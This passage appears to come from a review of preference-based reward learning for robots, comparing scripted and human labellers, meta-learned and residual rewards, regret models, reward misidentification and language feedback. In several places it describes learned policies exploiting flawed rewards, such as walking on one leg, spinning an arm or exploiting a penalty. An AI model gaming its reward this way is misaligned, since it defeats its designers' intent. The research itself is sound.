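A script is also always available and can answer twelve questions in each of 200 sessions without fatigue. An oracle can distinguish two movements that look identical to a person, which matters for disagreement sampling because it tends to select close comparisons. The equal teacher partly accounts for this by declaring ties, but it still uses the exact reward totals and never misjudges how close they are.

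Finally, the script's reward may not describe what people want. Lee and colleagues found that Walker, when trained on the benchmark's own reward, could get the maximum score while walking on one leg. A reward model that copied this reward perfectly would have a normalised return of about 1 but would still reward the one-legged walk.

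## Experiments that replace the scripted teacher with people

When people replace the scripted teacher, a new method's saving in labels can shrink in two ways. Each human label may give the reward model less information than a scripted one, and the method may lose its advantage over older methods. Most studies with people test only whether that advantage remains.

In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024, excluding work on language models. Only 22 studies tested an algorithm on people other than their own authors, and only 41% of those 22 included any non-experts.

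### How often people answer wrongly

Early comparisons used video games because each game has an official score to check people's answers against. In the Atari experiments by Christiano and colleagues, human labels usually did as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels. By that measure, 5,500 human labels are equivalent to about 3,300 scripted ones. The researchers suspected that human labels did worse because contractors made mistakes, were inconsistent with one another, and labelled at uneven rates, which concentrated the labels in a few parts of a game. In Q\*bert, the program trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

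In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had the program imitate an expert's recorded games before anyone compared clips. Contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning then gave either 3,400 or 6,800 labels in each of nine games. They got 5 to 10% of the labels wrong, which had little effect in most games but a large effect in one.

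Rajaram and colleagues cite a higher figure from work on language models, where human labellers disagree with each other about 25% of the time. The figure is a rate of disagreement, not error. If two people want the same thing and each makes random mistakes on 15% of pairs, they will disagree on $2\times0.15\times0.85$, or about 25%, of pairs. By the same formula, the Atari contractors' error rates imply disagreement on 10 to 18% of pairs.

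### Pretraining on ten earlier tasks

Hejna and Sadigh reduced the number of labels by starting from a reward model already trained on related tasks. A robot with plenty of data on opening windows and drawers shouldn't need thousands of labels to learn to open doors.

They used MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), an algorithm that looks for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task quickly. Let $\psi$ be the reward model's weights and $L_i$ the cross-entropy loss on comparisons from earlier task $i$. At each step of pretraining, the software

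1. draws four earlier tasks and 32 comparisons from each;
2. makes a copy of the weights for each task and adjusts it to fit that task's comparisons, which is the inner update, $\psi_i=\psi-\alpha\nabla L_i(\psi)$;
3. tests each adjusted copy on 32 more comparisons from the same task;
4. changes the original weights so that the adjusted copies would have done better, which is the outer update, $\psi\leftarrow\psi-\beta\nabla\sum_i L_i(\psi_i)$.

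Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the adjustments. MAML trains weights that a few labels can turn into a good reward for any one of the tasks. Ordinary pretraining would instead fit one reward to all the tasks at once, so if they included opening a drawer and closing it, the two would partly cancel out.

On a new task, labels arrive in batches. After each batch, the software resets the reward model to its pretrained weights and repeats the inner update on all the labels collected so far. Without the reset, the model would drift from the weights that pretraining made easy to adapt. A version that skipped the reset generally beat PEBBLE but did worse than the full method.

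Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on six new Meta-World tasks with a scripted teacher. They allowed 200 labels for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping a puck into a hole. These budgets are one-twentieth of the largest ones used in the PEBBLE paper. The method succeeded nearly 100% of the time on almost every task, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful with so few labels.

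PEBBLE may not have needed its largest label budgets, however. In Liang and colleagues' tests, it opened the drawer 94% of the time with 5,000 labels, which would make the saving in labels on that task about fivefold. But the pretrained method did almost as well on three tasks when the researchers halved its labels again.

The pretraining also requires policies that already work on the earlier tasks. There were ten of these tasks, each with 25 variants, such as different door positions. For every variant, the researchers recorded 15 episodes by a working policy, along with episodes by policies for other variants and other tasks and a few episodes of random movement. They then generated 6,000 labels per variant from the known reward. A company without known rewards could generate labels by preferring episodes from each task's own policy to episodes from policies trained for other tasks, but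 it would still need working policies. The earlier tasks must also share the new task's states and actions. If the new task is very different from the earlier ones, Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better.

### What changed when people answered

In the main human trials, one expert trained two policies with each method. The question budget per policy was 36 for moving a point to a goal, 48 for a two-jointed arm called Reacher, 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door.

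The pretrained method did better than PEBBLE on the two goal-reaching tasks and learned to close the window, which PEBBLE never did. PEBBLE made progress on closing the door, probably because an arm can shut a door by slamming into it. Pretraining encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, so knowledge from earlier tasks can also hinder learning.

The pretrained method's questions were also easier to answer. Near the end of the window task, it showed the person a closed window and an open one to compare, while PEBBLE showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. On both Meta-World tasks, the person skipped fewer of the pretrained method's questions and gave answers that matched the true reward more often, an advantage that scripted tests understate.

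Three more people, all familiar with robot learning, trained Reacher with 48 labels per policy. The pretrained method beat PEBBLE for all four users. Its performance began to fall when a user's answers matched the true reward less than 75% of the time. At 75%, random errors leave about 0.19 bits of information in each answer, roughly a third as much as at 90%. Four users are too few to locate the threshold precisely.

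Hejna and Sadigh then tested the method on a physical Franka arm, using policies trained in simulation with a scripted teacher instead of human labels. The teacher provided 200 labels for reaching and 2,000 for pushing a block. The arm ended an average of about 6 cm from each of two reaching targets, compared with 10.5 and 13 cm for PEBBLE. For two block-pushing targets, the average errors were 6 and 19 cm, compared with 17 and 28 cm. The researchers counted a reach as successful within 2.5 cm and a push within 5 cm, so the average error exceeded the threshold for all four targets.

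### Correcting a rough reward

Engineers without ten solved tasks may still be able to write a rough reward. *Residual Reward Models* keeps this prior reward, $r_0$, fixed and adds a learned correction, $r'$:

$$\hat r(s,a)=r_0(s,a)+r'\big(s,a,r_0(s,a)\big)$$

For the mug, the prior could be minus the distance from the gripper to the mug, so a gripper 0.3 metres away would get −0.3. This draws the arm towards the mug before anyone answers a question, which makes the early clips worth comparing. But it doesn't reward moving the mug to the shelf, so the correction must learn that from the labels. The correction is a neural network whose output stays between −1 and 1. The software scales down any prior that varies much more than that, so that the prior doesn't outweigh the labels.

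In simulation, policies trained on the prior alone succeeded at most 60% of the time on the tasks of unlocking a door and pressing a button, and adding the correction raised this to 100%. The method still learned to press the button when the prior was reversed, because the correction learned to treat low rewards from the prior as good, but the reversed prior slowed learning on the door task.

Five volunteers labelled clips of a simulated arm opening a window. The arm received 400 labels in batches of 20, with a prior that only rewarded moving the hand towards the object. Learning curves from five runs show that it learned faster and succeeded more often than an arm trained with PEBBLE.

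The screen showed the volunteers each clip's total true reward, which a robot's owner would not have. They could consult it if they couldn't decide, and the researchers asked them to avoid ties. On the hardest pairs, where people are most likely to guess, a volunteer could therefore copy the scripted teacher's answer. Even so, in some comparisons most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect.

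In a separate test with scripted mistakes, a small rise in the error rate sharply reduced success. On the button task, adding a hand-written prior to Meta-Reward-Net raised success from 16% to 99% when 10% of labels were wrong, but only from 2% to 46% when 15% were wrong. Labellers as accurate as the Atari contractors would make just few enough mistakes to avoid this drop.

*Residual Reward Models* also describes a test on a physical Franka arm, again with policies trained in simulation on scripted labels. After 800,000 steps of simulated practice, the paper's method picked up a block and carried it to a target in 95% of attempts, while PEBBLE never succeeded. On an easier pushing task, the paper's method succeeded in 95% of attempts and PEBBLE in 90%.

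### Labelling bad behaviour in advance

Muslimani and Taylor start from recordings of a robot moving at random, which are even easier to obtain. Nearly all such behaviour is bad, so their method, SDP (sub-optimal data pre-training), gives every recorded step the lowest possible reward, usually zero, and trains the reward model to predict it. Without this, a new reward model would make arbitrary guesses about random movement, and the teacher would have to use labels to correct them. The robot then practises for a while before the teacher is asked the first questions, so that the teacher doesn't just see more random movement.

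With scripted teachers, adding SDP to four existing methods on nine tasks significantly improved performance or learning speed in 23 of 36 combinations, and never significantly reduced either. But SDP depends on the recordings showing poor behaviour. When the researchers used recordings of a skilled policy instead, the reward model learned to assign low reward to good behaviour, and training failed.

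Sixteen people then compared two-second clips of simple simulated tasks. Seven gave 40 labels per policy for swinging up a pendulum, and twelve gave 48 per policy for balancing a pole on a moving cart (three people did both). Each participant trained one policy with SDP and one with PEBBLE, in a session of 1 to 1.5 hours. On both tasks, SDP was significantly better than PEBBLE in either final performance or learning speed. On the cart task, SDP did about as well with human teachers as with scripted ones.

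This is stronger evidence than a trial with one expert, but 12 of the 16 participants had a background in AI or machine learning. The researchers report that SDP's results didn't differ significantly between demographic groups, but a comparison of groups this small could easily miss a real difference. On the pendulum, policies trained by people with a computer science background averaged 642 and those trained by other participants averaged 328, but even this difference was not statistically significant.

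A researcher also told participants that the pole should swing up and balance, that the clip with the higher pole was better, and that spinning rapidly was usually worse than barely moving. Participants watched examples of success and failure and did a practice round. The study therefore tested whether people can apply a stated rule to video clips, which is easier than working out what they want.

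### Ten labels and a video model

In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used as few as ten labels. Their method, VOTP, extends those labels to thousands of unlabelled pairs of clips. A video model trained on clips of everyday human activities turns each robot clip into a list of numbers, so that clips of similar behaviour get similar lists.

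Optimal transport, a method for matching two collections at the lowest total cost, then pairs labelled clips with unlabelled ones. Suppose a person preferred clip A to clip B, and the software has to label clips C and D. Each clip has the same total weight to share out, and most of it goes to similar clips:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The score in favour of C multiplies the weights that match C with A and D with B, subtracts the product for the opposite matching, and divides by the largest possible value:

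$$\frac{0.4\times0.4-0.1\times0.1}{0.25}=0.6$$

With ten labelled pairs, the software combines the evidence from all ten. It keeps a new label only if the score passes a threshold, which was between 0.15 and 0.45 in the simulated tasks. These generated labels were 90 to 99% accurate on six of seven sets of recordings, but only 67% accurate on the seventh, sweeping a puck into a hole.

The robot learns a policy from existing recordings, without practising, so even a useless reward can produce decent behaviour if the recordings are good. Luu and colleagues measured this by setting every reward to zero. The table shows those results beside the results from ten scripted or ten human labels. The walking and hopping scores are on a scale where an expert policy gets about 100, and the others are success rates in percent.

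| Recordings | All rewards zero | True reward | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half expert | 53.6 | 104.5 | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, half expert | 100.7 | 109.9 | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Walker, partly trained | 19.4 | 72.6 | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Open a door | 59.6 | 79.2 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Open a drawer | 61.0 | 83.2 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Slide a plate | 38.4 | 56.0 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
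| Sweep into a hole | 46.6 | 65.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 54.2 | 81.6 | 78.6 | 75.5 |

Human labels add 21.3 points to the average and scripted labels add 24.4, so human labels provide about 87% of the benefit. Replacing the script with people lowers the overall average by only 4%, but that understates the difference because 54.2 points of the average come from the recordings alone.

The average also obscures a failure on the half-expert Walker recordings, where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. That drop is far larger than the variation between runs would explain, and it left the score below the 100.7 achieved with a reward of zero, which needs no labels. With only ten labels, a single error is a 10% error rate, and a person who errs on one pair in ten has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake.

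The human labels for walking and hopping came from an existing collection, while four people from outside robotics labelled the four tasks that involve objects. On those four tasks, the success rate averaged 67.6% with scripted labels and 67.2% with human labels.

On another set of hopper recordings, scripted labels didn't work with any of the methods tested, even in large numbers, so Luu and colleagues used human labels for this set in their main results. With ten human labels, VOTP scored 91.1, slightly more than the 87.5 from the true reward. The comparison of human and scripted labels omits this set, so the scripted teachers' average of 78.6 excludes this failure.

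VOTP is also the only one of these methods whose researchers tested it on a physical arm with human labels. A Sawyer arm learned from 40 to 50 recorded attempts at each task, half of them successful, and a person labelled five pairs for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. The arm then lifted the banana in eight of ten attempts and opened the drawer in seven of ten. When it used the human labels without the ones VOTP generated, it succeeded in five of ten attempts on each task. With only ten attempts behind each result, luck could explain much of the difference.

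### Where the gap is small

People come closest to matching a scripted teacher when success is easy to see, such as an open drawer or an upright pole, and they have been told what counts as success. The walking benchmark also rewards saving energy, which is hard to judge from a short clip and may be one reason human labels did worse there. It also helps if the method shows people behaviours that are clearly different, or if most of the information comes from earlier tasks, a rough reward or good recordings.

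The tests with people have mostly covered easy tasks. Muslimani and Taylor chose their tasks because those tasks needed few labels. Hejna and Sadigh had people give the labels for closing windows and doors, but used a script for sweeping, which took 2,500 labels. We don't know whether a person's answers would stay accurate over that many labels.

In all these studies, the researchers also chose the goal and judged the result by the benchmark's own reward or success rule. If a volunteer preferred a graceful movement to a high-scoring one, that preference would have counted as an error, and a robot that learned it would have scored lower. Researchers could instead let participants choose how the robot should behave and then ask them whether it does, much as the mini-golf study asked people to rate the final shot. Without that, the results show how well people can convey a goal they were given,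 but not how well a robot can learn a goal they chose themselves.

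## How people judge robot behaviour and how reward models misread them

More labels can average out random mistakes, but some errors may remain however many similar labels a person gives. The software may be wrong about what people compare when they choose a clip, or two reward functions may fit every label equally well but lead to very different behaviour.

### Total reward or good decisions?

The reward models described so far assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, called its partial return because a clip covers only part of a task. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a clip starts and ends. One of their examples compares two clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car escapes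 a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fell short of the best possible ones. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big[R_\sigma+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big],$$

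where $R_\sigma$ is the partial return and $V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward the robot can still earn from state $s$. Regret is zero if every action was optimal. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, except that the clip with the lower regret is now more likely to win.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, which is five moves away. In clip A it drives two moves towards the destination. In clip B it drives two moves the wrong way and ends on a coin.

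| | Partial return | Best total from the start | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: towards the destination | −2 | 45 | 47 | 0 |
| B: away from it, to a coin | −1 | 45 | 43 | 3 |

The partial-return model gives a 27% chance that a person prefers A, and the regret model gives 95%. When results are partly random, regret uses the average result of each action, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

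Knox and colleagues tested both models on a similar game. They recruited people online, taught them the rules and what everything on the map was worth, and showed each person 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Removing participants who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 answers from 50 people. Both models used the true reward to predict these answers. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the person's actual answer a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret is therefore the better model, but neither predicts individual answers well.

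Knox and colleagues then fitted reward functions to the answers. With about 180 labels or more, both the regret model and the partial-return model always led to near-optimal driving. With roughly 18 to 90 labels, the regret model did so more often. In this small game, more labels could largely make up for using the wrong model. But the researchers had also collected a second set of comparisons specifically to help the partial-return model. Without those comparisons, it did worse than driving at random.

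Regret is harder to compute because every change to the reward also changes the best total the robot can earn from each state. Knox and colleagues approximated these totals with a set of policies computed in advance, for a reward with known features on a 10-by-10 grid. *SP3O* (2026) raises another objection, that the regret model assumes people can estimate how good each action is, and proposes a model between the two. The game provides some evidence against this objection, because Knox and colleagues designed it so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best move often wasn't, and regret still predicted people's answers better.

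Most preference-based methods use the partial-return formula anyway. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that if people judge by regret, these methods learn an action's advantage (how it compares with the best available action) and use it as the reward. This could matter when the surroundings change. For example, driving around a parked car is the best action only while the car is there, but the reward for arriving stays the same after the car is gone.

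The scripted teachers in B-Pref also answer by partial return, so a reward model tested on them gets answers that fit its assumption. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids partial-return labels because they don't match human judgements. Its simulated teacher compares whole runs instead of short segments. If two whole runs start and end in the same states and nothing is random, the two models predict the same answer.

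### Teaching people to answer as the software assumes

If the model doesn't fit people's answers, researchers can also try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game. They aimed to change how people used their values to choose between clips, without changing the values themselves.

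| Change | People per group | Answers closer to partial return? | Answers closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, ask about another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

Showing people the numbers isn't possible in practice, because calculating them requires the reward that the robot is trying to learn. Teaching people is possible but demanding. Participants who learned to calculate regret and then learned a second game reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned partial return. They may also have had less room to improve, because in the second game untrained people's answers already fitted the regret model better than trained people's answers fitted the partial-return model.

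Researchers tested whether simply rewording the question would change people's answers. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", and the others asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". In a version of the game with random events, one rewording significantly shifted answers towards the regret model, although the researchers had designed that wording to favour a different model.

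Answers can fit the model better and still produce a worse reward function. Teaching people to follow partial return in the original game made their answers fit that model much more closely, but the rewards learned from those answers were worse than the rewards learned from untrained people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial identifiability. Participants also worked towards a goal the researchers had chosen, as in most of the earlier studies.

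### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

Even if people answer exactly as the software assumes, the learned reward can depend on the wrong things. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this reward misidentification in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. A misidentified reward predicts new labels well, but a policy trained on it does badly under the true reward.

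The study used three simulated tasks: moving an arm's tip to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching a patient's itch. The researchers added different amounts of random movement to a skilled policy to produce good and bad attempts, then labelled 52,326 pairs of attempts using the true reward. The reward model's inputs included all the information needed to work out that reward.

| Task | New pairs predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
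|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the policy trained on the true reward, so poor policy training doesn't explain these failures. For reaching, the scores were 45.0 and 3.4.

In nearly every recorded attempt at the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a lower value of "spoon position minus mouth position" instead of a smaller distance between the two. Both fall as the spoon nears the mouth from the front, but the first keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

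The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the recordings, faster joint movement came with slightly higher reward, and the reward model learned a small bonus for speed. Suppose reaching the target is worth 1 point and each unit of joint speed is worth 0.01. If recorded speeds never exceed 5, the bonus is at most 0.05 and hardly affects any prediction. Spinning at a speed of 200 would add 2 points, twice the value of reaching the target. This error doesn't show up on the test pairs because none of them contain such spinning.

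The reward model was trained on 52,326 labels, but that is exactly the number of pairs that 324 attempts can form, so the labels cover only a modest range of behaviour. More comparisons of the same attempts would not add examples of an arm spinning at full speed or a spoon behind a head.

### What makes misidentification worse

Tien and colleagues varied the experiment to find out what contributes to the problem:

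- **Irrelevant inputs.** Removing information that the true reward doesn't use, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, because the spoon's position does matter and the model had simply used it wrongly.
- **Wrong answers.** Random labelling errors made policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.
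- **Missing inputs.** In a separate feeding test, the policy succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe the food, and 4% when it couldn't. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food.
- **Complicated conditions.** A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. More data, larger networks, perfect labels and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed to teach this. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added an input that stated whether a scratch had just happened.

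Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for straying from recorded behaviour, but the policy exploited the penalty and did even worse.

In these experiments, people labelled a fixed set of recordings once. If they had kept labelling as the robot learned, as in Christiano and colleagues' training loop, they could have rejected the spinning arm. But new clips would not make up for a missing input. For example, a robot that can't detect whether a mug is full may never learn why its owner dislikes some of its movements.

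### Asking for a reason

A person can often rule out a wrong explanation of their preference by saying why one clip is better. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box big enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, the labels alone can't distinguish a preference for size from a preference for red. The person can resolve this by adding "because it picks up the large box".

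The ReCouPLe method turns each clip into a list of numbers. A pretrained language model turns the reason into another list, which ReCouPLe treats as a direction in the same space. ReCouPLe then splits the clip's reward into a part that lies along this direction and a part that doesn't.

In a simplified example, the first part of each clip's reward measures size, the person's stated reason, and the second measures everything else, including colour. If the preferred clip scores 3 and 4 on these parts and the other clip scores 1 and 1, the total gap is 5, but only 2 of it comes from size. ReCouPLe trains the model so that the first part alone explains the person's choice. The stricter of its two versions also penalises the square of the remaining gap, here $3^2=9$, which pushes the model to stop using colour. The looser version only pushes the model to attribute more of the gap to the stated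 reason than to everything else, which suits comparisons where the clips differ in several ways that matter.

The main test used simulated tasks in which an arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others. After training, the researchers swapped the colours and checked how often the model still preferred the right clip. These are averages across the tasks:

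| Training | No reasons | Reasons used as an extra label | ReCouPLe, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, exact positions | 71% | 71% | 88% |
| Four tasks, exact positions | 86% | 85% | 88% |
| Two tasks, camera images | 42% | 55% | 85% |
| Four tasks, camera images | 71% | 89% | 99% |

Reasons helped most when the model used camera images, where colour is easy to pick up. When it used exact positions and trained on four tasks, reasons added almost nothing, probably because the wider range of tasks had already trained the model not to rely on colour. Varied training data can therefore partly replace reasons.

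In the two-task setting, Hwang and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000. The methods without ReCouPLe's split improved only slightly and soon levelled off. With ReCouPLe, accuracy on the picking task after the colour swap rose from 82% with 1,000 comparisons to 91% with 2,000. This is fairly direct evidence that more labels can resolve such a confusion when they come with reasons, but not otherwise.

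People may not need to explain every choice. Accuracy on the picking task was 78% with reasons for a quarter of the comparisons, 82% with reasons for all of them, and 60% with none. The method also worked with 16 different ways of saying that the cube was larger.

Reasons helped less on a new task. After training on three tasks with 2,000 comparisons each, the strict version predicted 66% of preferences correctly on a fourth, compared with 55% without reasons and 50% for guessing.

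In these experiments, the robots were simulated and a program generated all the labels and reasons. The reasons always named something that counted towards the reward. People, however, may give a reason that sounds sensible but didn't decide their choice, and ReCouPLe would then train the model to rely on it. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons from people may be unreliable or costly to collect.

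### Telling the robot to move faster

People can also comment on a single movement instead of comparing two. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), users typed remarks such as "move faster" or "move farther from the stove".

The software first has to learn what such remarks mean. It trains on pairs of recorded movements, each with a phrase that describes how the second differs from the first without expressing a preference. Training adjusts the numbers that represent the movements and the phrase until the phrase points in the direction from the first movement to the second.

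When a user then responds to a movement, the software

1. adds the phrase's numbers to the movement's numbers, which describes an imaginary, improved movement;
2. trains the reward model to prefer the improved movement to the one the user saw;
3. trains it to prefer the improved movement to those that other remarks would have produced.

One remark provides several comparisons. For example, if a movement scores 0.2 for speed and 0.6 for distance from the stove, and "move faster" adds 1 to speed, the improved movement scores 1.2 and 0.6. The model learns to rank this movement above the original. It also learns to rank it above a movement that scores 0.2 and 1.6, which "move farther from the stove" would have produced, because the user chose to mention speed rather than the stove.

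In simulation, the reward model learned faster from remarks than from ordinary comparisons. With more ordinary comparisons, the model became better at predicting preferences but worse at identifying the best movement, so prediction accuracy was again misleading.

Ten people then trained a real arm to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Each gave 20 comparisons and 20 typed remarks in separate sessions. After every five answers, they rated the movement that the robot currently scored highest. These ratings were significantly higher over the session with remarks. Remarks also scored 23.9% higher on average in a survey afterwards, and each took 11.3% less time than a comparison, including typing, because people had to watch only one movement. Nine of the ten called remarks time-efficient, compared with one for comparisons, but more people found comparisons convenient (eight, compared with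 six for remarks).

The study shows that remarks help a robot find a good option among 32 recorded movements, but it doesn't show that they can teach a robot a new skill. Preparing the system took 321 recorded movements and 496 phrases, most of them variations written by a language model. The robot could interpret remarks only about objects included in that preparation. Hirota and colleagues say that their method doesn't yet handle vague remarks such as "Be careful around that stove."

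### Correcting what the robot pays attention to

FLEX, a system from MIT and New York University, uses language to change which features the reward depends on. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a robot that carries coffee over a laptop until its user objects: "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model, GPT-4o, then makes up to three kinds of change:

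1. **Add.** If the current features don't explain the objection, it writes code for a new one, such as distance from the laptop.
2. **Generalise.** It guesses the intention behind the objection and widens the feature to match, here to all electronics.
3. **Mask.** It removes features that don't matter, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

The robot learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each feature, so FLEX doesn't use comparisons. But it addresses the problem of missing features, which also limits what a robot can learn from comparisons.

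On seven simple navigation problems, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 0 is the worst possible route and 1 is the best. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that could only remove them scored as low as 0.43. Asking the same language model to rewrite the feature list in one go scored between 0.64 and 0.99. In longer tests with a simulated arm, FLEX usually learned the right reward after one or two corrections, while the other methods got worse with more corrections.

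Twelve people then tried FLEX and the two more limited methods, typing five corrections for each. They watched a simulated arm because some of the alternatives moved erratically. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both for understanding their intent, but not for ease of use. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with demonstrations recorded on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward.

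The researchers again chose the preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. A language model can easily predict these, and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that FLEX breaks down when preferences are personal or counterintuitive. FLEX therefore works best when the user's own input is least necessary, because almost anyone could have supplied the same preference. It also ignores how strongly a person feels. "Stay even further away from the laptop" should raise the weight on a feature the robot already has, but FLEX uses corrections only to choose features.

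### How much a sentence is worth

A comparison provides at most one bit of information. If a user can ask for more or less of three things, and all six remarks are equally likely, each remark provides up to $\log_2 6\approx2.6$ bits. Software will misunderstand some remarks. In the two simulated tasks used by Hirota and colleagues, 15% and 17% of phrases pointed the wrong way for the pair of movements they described. If software misreads 15% of remarks as one of the other five at random, each remark still provides about 1.6 bits, compared with 0.4 for a comparison with the same error rate.

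By this rough estimate, a remark is worth about four comparisons and takes slightly less time. This probably overstates a remark's value, because misunderstandings aren't random. If the software takes "careful" to mean slow when the owner means farther away, it will make the same mistake every time, and repeating the remark will only reinforce the mistake. The owner would have to notice the robot slowing down and rephrase the request, or go back to choosing between two movements.

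## Experiments on robot arms

Many tests on physical arms, including Hejna and Sadigh's, use policies trained in simulation. Training on the arm itself is harder because every attempt takes real time and a person has to pick up any objects the arm drops.

### What practice costs

Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, logged how long each attempt by a small home-built arm took. The arm moved a cube from a table to a tray and back again, so nobody had to reset the scene between attempts. In a ten-minute pilot session, it succeeded in six of 11 attempts. Successes took 18 to 40 seconds, and failures could run to the 48-second limit. Failures accounted for 56% of the total attempt time.

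In later sessions, totalling 51 minutes, the arm spent about a quarter of its time returning to its starting position and waiting for the camera software to find the cube. The return was necessary because all the demonstrations for the cube-placing policy had begun from the same position. When each attempt began where the last one had ended, the policy failed five times out of five. Each success took 50 to 57 seconds of robot time, depending on the rule for calling for help, and two to ten seconds of a person's time, partly to fetch cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach.

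These policies had already learned their tasks from demonstrations, and a method that starts from scratch needs far more practice. The arm in *Residual Reward Models* practised for 800,000 simulated steps to learn to pick up a block and carry it to a target. Telrandhe and Sharma's arm took 48 seconds for 800 steps. At that speed, the same practice would take about 13 hours of movement, or 18 hours with the same share of overhead, assuming nothing breaks.

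Labels can also take longer to collect. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that collecting 200 preference rankings for one task on a physical robot took about a day. If a day means eight hours, each ranking took 2.4 minutes, more than five times as long as the slowest comparisons of finished videos in Lyu and colleagues' studies. Running the robot probably accounts for much of the difference.

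An operator often watches a robot arm while it explores and takes over when necessary to prevent damage. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that operators get tired, react at uneven speeds and are expensive. They found that operators mainly stepped in when the arm hovered around one spot, kept moving away from the object or was about to hit something. In these cases, their software steers the arm back towards a single recorded demonstration. After eight minutes of training, an arm with this help inserted a USB plug in 50 of 50 attempts. An arm that started with 20 demonstrations but had no such help succeeded in 20 of 50. A person still had to mark whether each attempt had succeeded.

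Some tasks also use up the objects. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) needed about 33 potatoes to record 200 strokes of a robot-held knife.

### Starting from a competent policy

Recent work avoids much of this practice by first training the policy to imitate demonstrations. Researchers often start from a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. Practice then only has to improve behaviour that already works some of the time.

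*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pretrained model fixed and trains a small network to adjust the movements the model outputs. The training discourages large changes, so the arm refines its existing behaviour instead of exploring freely. Within a few hours of practice, success at a difficult screw-insertion task rose from 20% to 65%. *VLA-Precision* (Su, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 98.3% on nine precise chemistry tasks after 45.8 minutes of training per task. It also reports that an earlier method without a large pretrained model averaged 12.1 hours of robot time per task.

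Practice in *RL Token* relied on a person to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. These marks record whether the robot finished the task, but not whether the user liked how it did so. Tian and colleagues describe an arm that learned from several people's demonstrations to pick up a bag of chips. It often squeezed the middle of the bag, although the user wanted it to hold the edge and keep the chips whole.

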